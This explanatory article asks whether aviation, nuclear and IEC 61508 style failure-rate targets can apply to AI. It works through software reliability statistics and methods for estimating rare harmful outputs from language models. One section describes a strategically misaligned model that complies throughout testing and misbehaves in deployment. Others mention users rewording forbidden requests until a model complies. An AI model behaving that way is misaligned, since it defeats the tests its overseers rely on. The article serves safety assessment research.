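# Can frequency-based risk targets be applied to adversarial and systematic AI failures?

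## What is a frequency-based risk target, and what does it assume?

A frequency-based risk target is a limit on how often a harmful failure may occur, measured per hour of operation, per demand on a system, or per year. Engineers design aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and railway signals to meet such limits, and regulators use them to decide whether a design is safe enough. In the best-known example, from civil aviation, any one type of catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can observe an aircraft for that long, so engineers collect data on how often individual parts fail and use it to calculate how often the whole system will fail.

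It is less clear whether the method applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI failures come from faults left by training, and others could come from a model that chooses when to misbehave. A limit on frequency is meaningful for such failures only if they occur at a reasonably stable rate, which is only one of the assumptions engineers make in these calculations.

### Risk as three questions

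*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. It defines risk as the whole set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and a measure of the damage. It distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much larger in a rowboat than in a liner.

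Engineers often use a shorter formula. TU Delft's online textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives it as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. For example, suppose one accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of killing one person, and another has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand. Both come to 0.001 expected deaths per year, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick therefore ranked the scenarios by severity and added up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great.

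To set a frequency-based target, a regulator picks a level of harm, such as the loss of an aircraft with its passengers, and limits how often it may occur. The simplest definition of risk in Paté-Cornell (2025), the probability that a system or procedure fails in a given time frame, comes closest to what the target limits.

Critics of early reactor studies objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete, so the real danger may be something the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts can add a category for "other" scenarios and estimate its frequency as they would for any other category. The evidence is that no such scenario has happened yet, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much this should lower the estimate. The reply is sound, but it is more reassuring for a technology with decades of operation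 than for a new one.

### Three targets in use

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). A typical system is a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Analysts estimate the risk without the controller, then choose the level needed to reduce that risk to one they are prepared to tolerate. Each higher level cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten.

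| Level | Function needed once a year or less: average probability of failure on demand | Function needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The choice of column depends on how often the function is needed, not how often the device runs. The computer behind a car's airbag runs whenever the car does, but the airbag is rarely needed. At the upper limit of level 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, a continuously running function would fail dangerously about once in 11,400 years.

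The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance for aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. Failures that significantly reduce safety margins may occur on the order of 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour, "hazardous" ones 10⁻⁷ times, and "catastrophic" ones, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, 10⁻⁹ times. These limits apply to the average across all aircraft of a type. Engineers predict how many times the failure will occur over those aircraft's operating lives, then divide by the total hours they will fly.

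The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from the design of aircraft systems. That left 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such causes together. It was impractical to check that all the hazards on an aircraft together stayed below this total, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately.

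The FAA applies the number only to what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. Meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. In addition, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however low its calculated probability.

Nuclear regulators use core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of reactor operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a limit of one large core melt in 10,000 reactor-years as a trial objective in 1983, according to its history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. It dropped the number from its final policy in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "subsidiary benchmark". The policy's main quantitative objectives limit the risk to people. For example, the risk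 of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. Guidance drafted by NRC staff (1997) paired the core damage figure with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year on large early releases of radioactive material.

One core damage accident in 10,000 years is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the aviation figure, although the two limits apply to different kinds of event. The Commission decided in 1990 that such figures were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. Both industries therefore still rely on judgement about safety, with the number as support.

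### The model underneath

The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, λ (lambda). The probability that a part fails within time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. Under this assumption parts do not age, so a working part is as likely to fail during an hour of use in its tenth year as in its first. Real parts do wear out, but treating the rate as constant works because mechanics inspect and replace them before the rate climbs.

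Engineers then combine the failure probabilities of individual parts. If two failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the likelihood of the other, the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. A system made of mediocre parts can therefore have an extremely low calculated failure rate.

The data must also come from conditions that resemble the intended use. In software engineering, a system's operational profile is the distribution of inputs and conditions it encounters, and a failure rate measured under one profile may be useless under another. The FAA lets manufacturers support their assumptions with experience from similar systems if they account for differences in design, workload and environment.

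A frequency-based target also assumes that the causes of failure do not react to the assessment. This seldom needs stating for hardware. A bearing does not behave differently because it is being inspected, and nothing times a valve's failure to coincide with an outage of its backup.

### A worked example

Suppose a flight control function has two redundant channels, either of which can do the job alone. Each channel has a sensor, a processor and an actuator, which fail at rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A channel fails if any of its parts fails, so the rates add up to λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. A single channel would exceed the target rate for catastrophic failures by a factor of ten thousand.

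Suppose a flight lasts five hours and the crew confirms before take-off that both channels work. The probability that a given channel fails during the flight is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the channels fail independently, the probability of losing both is the square of this, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. That is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, half the rate the target allows.

The margin depends on the check before take-off. If a channel could fail unnoticed and mechanics tested the channels only every 500 hours, the same calculation would give 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the target. The FAA calls such unnoticed faults latent failures and requires manufacturers to eliminate the significant ones as far as practical.

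A common cause increases the risk more. Suppose that one channel failure in a hundred comes from something that disables both channels together, such as the loss of a shared power supply. These events occur at a hundredth of λ, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is two hundred times the earlier result and a hundred times the target. A third channel would not help if it drew on the same supply. To get back under 10⁻⁹, the engineers would have to show that fewer than about one failure in 20,000 has a shared cause, which data on individual parts cannot show. If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA's examples of common causes include fluid leaks and local fires, but also mistakes in requirements, design and maintenance.

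### Frequency and degree of belief

The word "probability" covers two ideas in these calculations. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, including trials not yet carried out, and reserved "probability" for a degree of belief, a number that expresses how confident someone is in a claim. Frequencies provide the scale for degrees of belief. Someone with a confidence of 0.632 that a horse will win tomorrow is as confident as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The race takes place only once, so it has no frequency. A single claim can also involve both ideas. If an engineer is 90 percent confident that a part fails less than once in a million hours, the failure rate is a frequency and the 90 percent is a degree of belief about it. The aviation and nuclear targets limit the frequency.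 Whether a limit on the degree of belief could serve the same purpose is a separate question.

### Random, systematic and adversarial failure

A random failure, such as a stuck relay or a cracked solder joint, occurs by chance at a roughly stable rate. AI systems have random failures too, because they run on hardware. For example, a stray particle may flip a bit in memory and garble a model's output. Engineers devised the method for random failures, which break none of its assumptions as long as someone replaces ageing parts.

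A systematic failure results from a fault in design, specification or training, and recurs whenever its trigger does. If a programmer confuses feet with metres in the software of an altitude warning, every aircraft with that software will give the wrong warning in the same circumstances. An AI example would be a vision system that misses pedestrians at night because it was trained only on daytime photographs. Two copies of the system will miss the same pedestrian, so the assumption of independence fails and the second copy adds no protection. Test evidence is also less likely to match use, because the failure rate depends on how often the trigger occurs. If the trigger occurs in one journey in ten thousand for one owner and one in ten for another, the same product will have failure rates that differ a thousandfold.

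Engineers have long treated systematic faults separately from random hardware failures. The FAA distinguishes an error, such as a design mistake, from the failure it may cause. Because nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, the FAA relies on a disciplined development process to find errors. IEC 61508 likewise has a rating for the quality of a device's design, separate from the calculation for random hardware failures. How far testing can quantify software faults has long been disputed.

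In an adversarial failure, an agent causes harm by choosing its actions in response to the defences. A saboteur who studies the two-channel system above will cut the shared power supply rather than wait for two independent faults to coincide, so the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ does not describe his chance of success. Similarly, a user might keep rewording a forbidden request until an AI model complies. Such failures violate the assumption that causes do not react to the assessment. They tend to violate the other assumptions too, because the adversary looks for conditions that the tests left out, makes separate defences fail together, and changes the rate of attack when the defences change.

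The FAA and the NRC both leave sabotage out of their numerical risk targets. Aircraft manufacturers must account for external events such as lightning and bird strikes, but the FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 safety goals, saying there was no basis for measuring the risk, but it said it intended to keep that risk very low by other means.

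### Misaligned models and safety cases

With AI, the adversary could also be the system itself. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, but it is not necessarily an adversary. If it pursues those aims openly, both in tests and in use, it has a systematic fault that tests can reveal. The harder case is a model that behaves strategically, meaning that it chooses its actions based on how others will respond, for example by misbehaving only when that serves its aims. The term "strategic" describes a pattern of action and does not imply consciousness. A strategic misaligned model might comply throughout its tests, because failing one would lead its developer to retrain it, and then misbehave once it is in use.

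Numerical risk targets become a pressing question when a developer has to justify releasing a model. The developer may do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an AI model, the argument may be that the model cannot cause a certain harm, that barriers around it would stop an attempt, or that it has no tendency to try even though it could cause the harm and would have the opportunity.

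An argument of this last kind can be compared with the engineering targets. "It will not try" can hardly mean "never, under any circumstances", so a regulator will want to know how often the model might try. Even a small rate matters when a model is used heavily, since one that handles a hundred million requests a day and misbehaves seriously in one out of a billion will do so about every ten days. A million test conversations without an incident resemble a million trouble-free operations of a relay, but they may be weaker evidence. The relay's record counts because a faulty relay would have behaved differently in the tests. If a misaligned model can recognise a test and comply until it ends, it would produce the same million clean conversations as a well-behaved one.

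## Can failures caused by design faults be given a frequency?

A program does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same internal state. If it contains a fault, it fails whenever the fault's trigger occurs, and only then. It does not wear out. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software, taken by itself, is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that to that extent it is meaningless to talk about its reliability.

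### Where the randomness comes from

The standard answer is that the chance lies in the operational profile, that is, in which inputs the program happens to meet. A flight control program reads its sensors ten or more times a second, and the readings depend on the wind, the load and the pilot. Some of the possible inputs trigger the fault, and the failure rate is the rate at which the outside world supplies them. If Q(x) is the probability of input x under the operational profile, and F is the set of inputs on which the program fails, then the probability of failure per input is

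p = the sum of Q(x) over every x in F.

The program's faults determine F, and the conditions of use determine Q. If the program receives K inputs an hour and p stays constant, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). Butler and Finelli show that this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula for a part with a constant failure rate λ = Kp. A program with a design fault can therefore have a failure rate in the same mathematical sense as a relay, but the rate changes when the program is used in conditions with a different Q.

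Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that the reliability of computer operating systems differs greatly from site to site for this reason. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The rise in p can be bounded if the change of profile is bounded. For example, if no input becomes more than ten times as common, p can rise at most tenfold. But an input that never occurred under the old profile may lie in F, and the old record contains no information about it.

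Engineers who work with steel or concrete can load a beam well beyond what it will carry in use and infer that it will hold under a smaller load. This inference relies on continuity, which software generally lacks. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so surviving a hard test does not guarantee surviving an easier one. They added that building the same function in hardware would not help if the design were equally complex, because the failures come from faults in the design.

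### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, under conditions that match its intended use. If its failure rate is a constant λ, the probability of running that long without failing is e^(−λT). Statisticians conventionally reject any rate for which this probability is below 5 percent. The largest rate they would not reject, called the 95 percent upper limit, satisfies e^(−λT) = 0.05, so it equals −ln(0.05)/T, or about 3/T.

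T must be about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, to bring the limit down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testers can run many copies in parallel on different inputs, but a thousand copies would still need about 340 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new program, and the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence except through another long run without failure.

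The same reasoning applies to systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. After n demands without failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure per demand is about 3/n. A target of 10⁻⁴ per demand requires 30,000 demands without failure, which takes three weeks if the testers can simulate one a minute. Testing can therefore show statistically that a system meets a target at that level, even when its failures would come from design faults.

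Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer holds degrees of belief about the unknown failure rate. An observer who starts from a special kind of "complete ignorance" and then sees t₀ hours without failure should give the program a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the program an even chance of surviving another billion.

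An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of a system can reach a stronger conclusion about its reliability, but that conclusion then rests mostly on the opinion. For example, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and is prepared to test for only a thousand, must essentially have believed the million-hour figure before the test began.

### Why debugging does not close the gap

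Testing normally reveals faults, which programmers remove, so the program should become more reliable as testing goes on. Reliability growth models use the intervals between failures to predict how reliable the latest version is. If engineers could trust such a model far beyond the data, they might not need to wait 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment with six programs to estimate how much testing very high reliability would require. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They fitted a curve to this improvement and extended it to the reliability needed for a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, assuming ten inputs a second. The curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take, on average, 340,000 years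 of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the curve holds that far beyond the data.

Removing faults brings diminishing returns because the frequent ones show up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Removing one of these faults takes a very long time and barely improves the program.

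Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one, because testers can compress many years of use into a short test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time before the first failure at their target rate drops to 1.3 years. They set such cases aside because the systems they were concerned with, such as flight controls, need new inputs several times a second and cannot be slowed down.

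Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Engineers would have to relax the requirement to a level they could test or give up on measuring reliability, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini agreed about the limits but insisted that software should have numerical requirements wherever the rest of the risk is treated numerically. They thought a target of 10⁻⁹ was meaningful. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it amounts to a probability of about 0.1 that the failure in question ever happens, which is a reasonable requirement. Records from many copies in long service showed that some complex products had achieved very high reliability, but the difficulty was knowing this about a new product before it went into service.

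Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged this, but argued that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment reliably detects wrong answers. The operational profile is also uncertain. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a simulation must reproduce conditions that arise once in hundreds of millions of hours at roughly their true frequency, and nobody has observed flights for long enough to know that frequency. More computing power reduces the statistical term, 3/T, but does not reduce uncertainty about the operational profile.

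### Can several programs do what one cannot?

The two-channel flight control met its target because engineers could multiply the probabilities of independent failures. N-version programming is an attempt to do the same with software. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, and a voting mechanism adopts the majority answer.

Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, each of which fails on an input with probability p = 10⁻⁶. The majority vote is wrong if at least two versions fail on the same input. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3p², or 3 × 10⁻¹² per input, which at one input a second gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Assuming independence can therefore lower the estimated failure probability by a factor of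 as much as a million.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on average on seven in ten thousand. If failures were independent, two versions that each failed at this rate would fail together on only about one in two million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers' experiments confirmed the result, although there was some debate about the credibility of this kind of experiment.

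Separately written versions of a program may fail together because different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe another explanation, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one version fails, the input is more likely to be hard, and the other version is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in a thousand. Two versions both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and 1 percent of inputs are hard, so they fail together on one input in ten thousand. Multiplying their overall failure rates would wrongly give one in a million.

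Littlewood and Strigini report that extra versions do improve reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. The experiment does not settle how failures coincide in highly reliable programs, because the versions had to fail fairly often for the researchers to observe anything. Testing programs reliable enough to fly an aircraft would again take too long. Suppose each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and two versions fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 100-year test would probably reveal no joint failure, and anyone who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

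### How safety standards respond

IEC 61508 applies the numerical limits of its safety integrity levels (SILs) to random hardware failures. For systematic faults, it prescribes methods such as precise specification, restricted programming languages, code review and several layers of testing, with more demanding methods at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also highly recommends probabilistic testing at the top level, SIL 4, while stating that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

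Civil aviation separates the two kinds of failure more sharply. Its software standard, DO-178C, assigns software to levels A to E according to how serious the effects of a failure could be, and the level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. At level C, the tests must execute every statement in the program. At level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. The standard does not attach a failure rate to any level. DO-178C explains that existing methods for predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", and an earlier version, which Littlewood and Strigini quoted in 1993, gave much the same reason. The calculation behind the 10⁻⁹ target for an aircraft system therefore excludes software faults.

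Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allows numerical claims for software-based systems but limits them. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, states that the lowest probability of failure an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood and Strigini cited the same figure from a draft British guide of 1991. The limit may change, since the guide is due for review in December 2026. The principles behind the guide are also being revised, and the final version is due the same month, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

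Without a robust justification, an operator may claim a failure probability no lower than about 0.3 per demand. A stronger claim requires evidence of excellent development and a searching examination by people independent of the supplier. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing and normally expects 95 to 99 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴, the strongest permitted, at that confidence takes roughly 30,000 to 46,000 demands without a failure, which is within the range that testing can reach.

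The guide also limits how much operators can lower the claimed probability of failure by multiplying the probabilities for separate systems. If a critical function needs diverse safety systems and one of them uses a computer, another should not. For several low-grade computer systems in the same accident sequence, operators may claim a combined failure probability no lower than about 10⁻¹.

A companion guide from ONR applies the same caution to control systems whose own failure could start an accident. If such a system completes two years of commissioning without failing, the operator may assume 0.5 failures a year. This is less cautious than using the 95 percent limit, which would be 1.5 a year, but it is still high enough that the plant's safety has to depend mainly on something else. The guide also warns against assuming that failures are spread evenly across a system's functions. If a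 controller performs 100 different actions and fails once a year, one faulty action may account for every failure, so the operator cannot assume that each action fails only once a century.

### Does rigour deliver a rate?

A serious objection to using prescribed methods in place of measurement is that nobody has shown that a program developed with the methods for SIL 4 fails a thousand times less often than one developed with those for SIL 1, though it may be better. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that there was little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following them entitles a developer to claim. They complained that even for mathematical proof, nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

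A good track record gives limited assurance about the next project. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a development method that had succeeded in all n past projects. An observer who started with no opinion about the method should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation optimistically assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody verified the earlier successes.

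Defenders of the standards reply that a number nobody can measure is no better. Some engineers think that assigning probabilities to design faults wastes effort and encourages self-deception, and would rather improve the methods. Others have argued that software should be certified without a number because a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ can't be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They point out that anyone who argues that one set of practices is better than another is claiming that it makes accidents less frequent or makes us more confident that they will be rare, and both are claims about probability. They regard good practice mainly as evidence that a program may have no relevant faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate.

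They also rejected the fixed caps that others had attributed to them. A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves huge interacting systems, so it would be absurd to apply one limit to both. This is a strong criticism of 10⁻⁴ as an inherent limit on software, but the figure is easier to defend as a regulator's default, because it prevents a safety argument from relying on software performance that nobody has demonstrated. The objection does establish that a safety integrity level is not a measured failure rate for the software, although it is natural to read it as one.

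The difficulty is greater for AI, because the prescribed methods assume a program that people wrote and can inspect. Testing every decision in the code is less informative for a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic on every input and whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A single test can execute nearly all the code and reveal very little about the network's faults. The European railway software standard, EN 50716, does not recommend machine learning at any safety integrity level. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats 10⁻⁹ as only an analogy for alignment, the work of keeping AI systems compatible with human values, which lacks historical failure rates, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. Because developers can learn less from how an AI system was built, those who want a failure rate must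 rely more on observing what the system does.

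## Can the failure rate of an AI system that is not acting strategically be measured?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can give different outputs for the same input. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. An observer can therefore ask the same question ten thousand times and count the bad answers. This count can capture errors, bad habits learned in training and misbehaviour triggered by unusual inputs, as long as the model behaves the same when it is being tested.

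### A rate for each query

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it always picked the most probable next token. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. A single test answer is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a request that thousands of people will make.

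Each query x therefore has its own failure probability f(x), which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If Q(x) is again the probability of meeting x in use, the failure rate per query is

p = the sum of Q(x) × f(x) over every query x.

As with conventional software, the measured rate applies only to one operational profile. If all the failures concern one drug, a news story that makes questions about that drug fifty times as common will raise the rate fiftyfold. The rate also depends on how queries are worded. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasing could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

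A failure rate is a more modest claim than "the model will never do this". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that no finite set of observations can, in general, certify that a system behaves as required on an unlimited range of inputs. To estimate a rate, testers need only a random sample from a stated distribution and a reliable way to recognise failures. Recognising failures reliably is harder when they are rare. If real failures occur once in a million answers, an automatic judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real failure.

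Sampling also takes many answers when failures are rare. By the 3/n rule, it takes three million answers without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one in a million. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the rare event common and then corrects for the change. They altered a model's internal activity so that it complied more readily, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write some harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and uses more of the samples to continue half-written answers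 that look likely to become failures.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test of a thousand queries is unlikely to include the worst query in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad that query would be using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They start with m test queries from the same distribution as the n queries expected in use, where n is much larger than m. For each test query they measure the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They can compute the probability of a particular harmful sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, even if the model never writes that sentence during testing.

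They then convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory allows three shapes for the upper tail of a distribution, and the method assumes one of them, the Gumbel. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of S is approximately a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest test scores and extend the line. The highest score expected among n queries is roughly the score that one in n queries exceeds, so ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−ψ)).

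In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that the worst query elicits the behaviour. For example, suppose the top 1 percent of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and continuing at that rate takes it to 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7 percent of the time, although no test query came near that rate.

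In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict results for larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for an AI assistant and tested whether any led it to choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all test queries. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

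| Forecast | Upper-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of harmful instructions for any one query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of background instructions that led to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The upper-tail method was clearly better than the bell curve, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, enough to rate a system one or two safety integrity levels too high. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten in 72 percent of cases, and in 86 percent when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled whole answers and checked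 them for useful instructions, had an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer forecast would have taken too much computation. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. They also assumed that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, which excludes users who adapt their requests to the model's answers. They fit the forecast line to ten data points, so a different test sample can change it considerably.

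The method also requires some test queries to come closer to failure than others, so that near misses provide evidence about failures that the test did not produce. Littlewood and Strigini objected to extrapolating from one software test to another because software generally lacks this kind of continuity. Elicitation probabilities restore some of it, but perhaps not for every fault. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of characters, and responds normally to anything similar, the scores of ordinary queries will not reveal the fault.

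### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating the probability of failure by examining the network itself, without searching for inputs that make it fail. A neural network processes its input in successive layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. An analyst could describe the first layer's activations statistically, for example by their averages and how they vary together, and calculate how each later layer changes this description. A final layer would detect catastrophic actions, and the analyst would use its statistical description to calculate the probability that it detects one.

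Suppose the detector fires only when 20 patterns are present in the network at once, and each is present for one input in a hundred. If the patterns are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. Like the calculation for two flight control channels, this one is only as good as its assumption of independence. If a single cause always produces all 20 patterns together, the true probability is one in a hundred, and the estimate is too low by 38 orders of magnitude.

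The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example against its own proposal. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes the same function again and compares the two results, which always agree. A layer-by-layer description doesn't include where the first result came from, so the estimated chance of agreement is one half, as if the results were separate coin tosses. Accurate estimates are also computationally intractable in general, nobody yet knows how to build a reliable detector of catastrophic actions, and the result still depends on the chosen distribution of inputs.

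Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested an early version on language models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make the model produce a particular token, using tokens with true frequencies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They had measured the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. One method split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them in every possible way, which produced 4.3 billion artificial cases. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token.

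The search can also fail. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, which a safety assessor could easily mistake for evidence of safety. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, most strongly for the rarest tokens, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event through a series of intermediate stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. Its estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities but scattered more widely from token to token. Parulekar and Liu present these estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as guaranteed limits. Like Wu and Hilton, they studied single tokens, inputs made of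 independently chosen tokens, and models of at most four layers.

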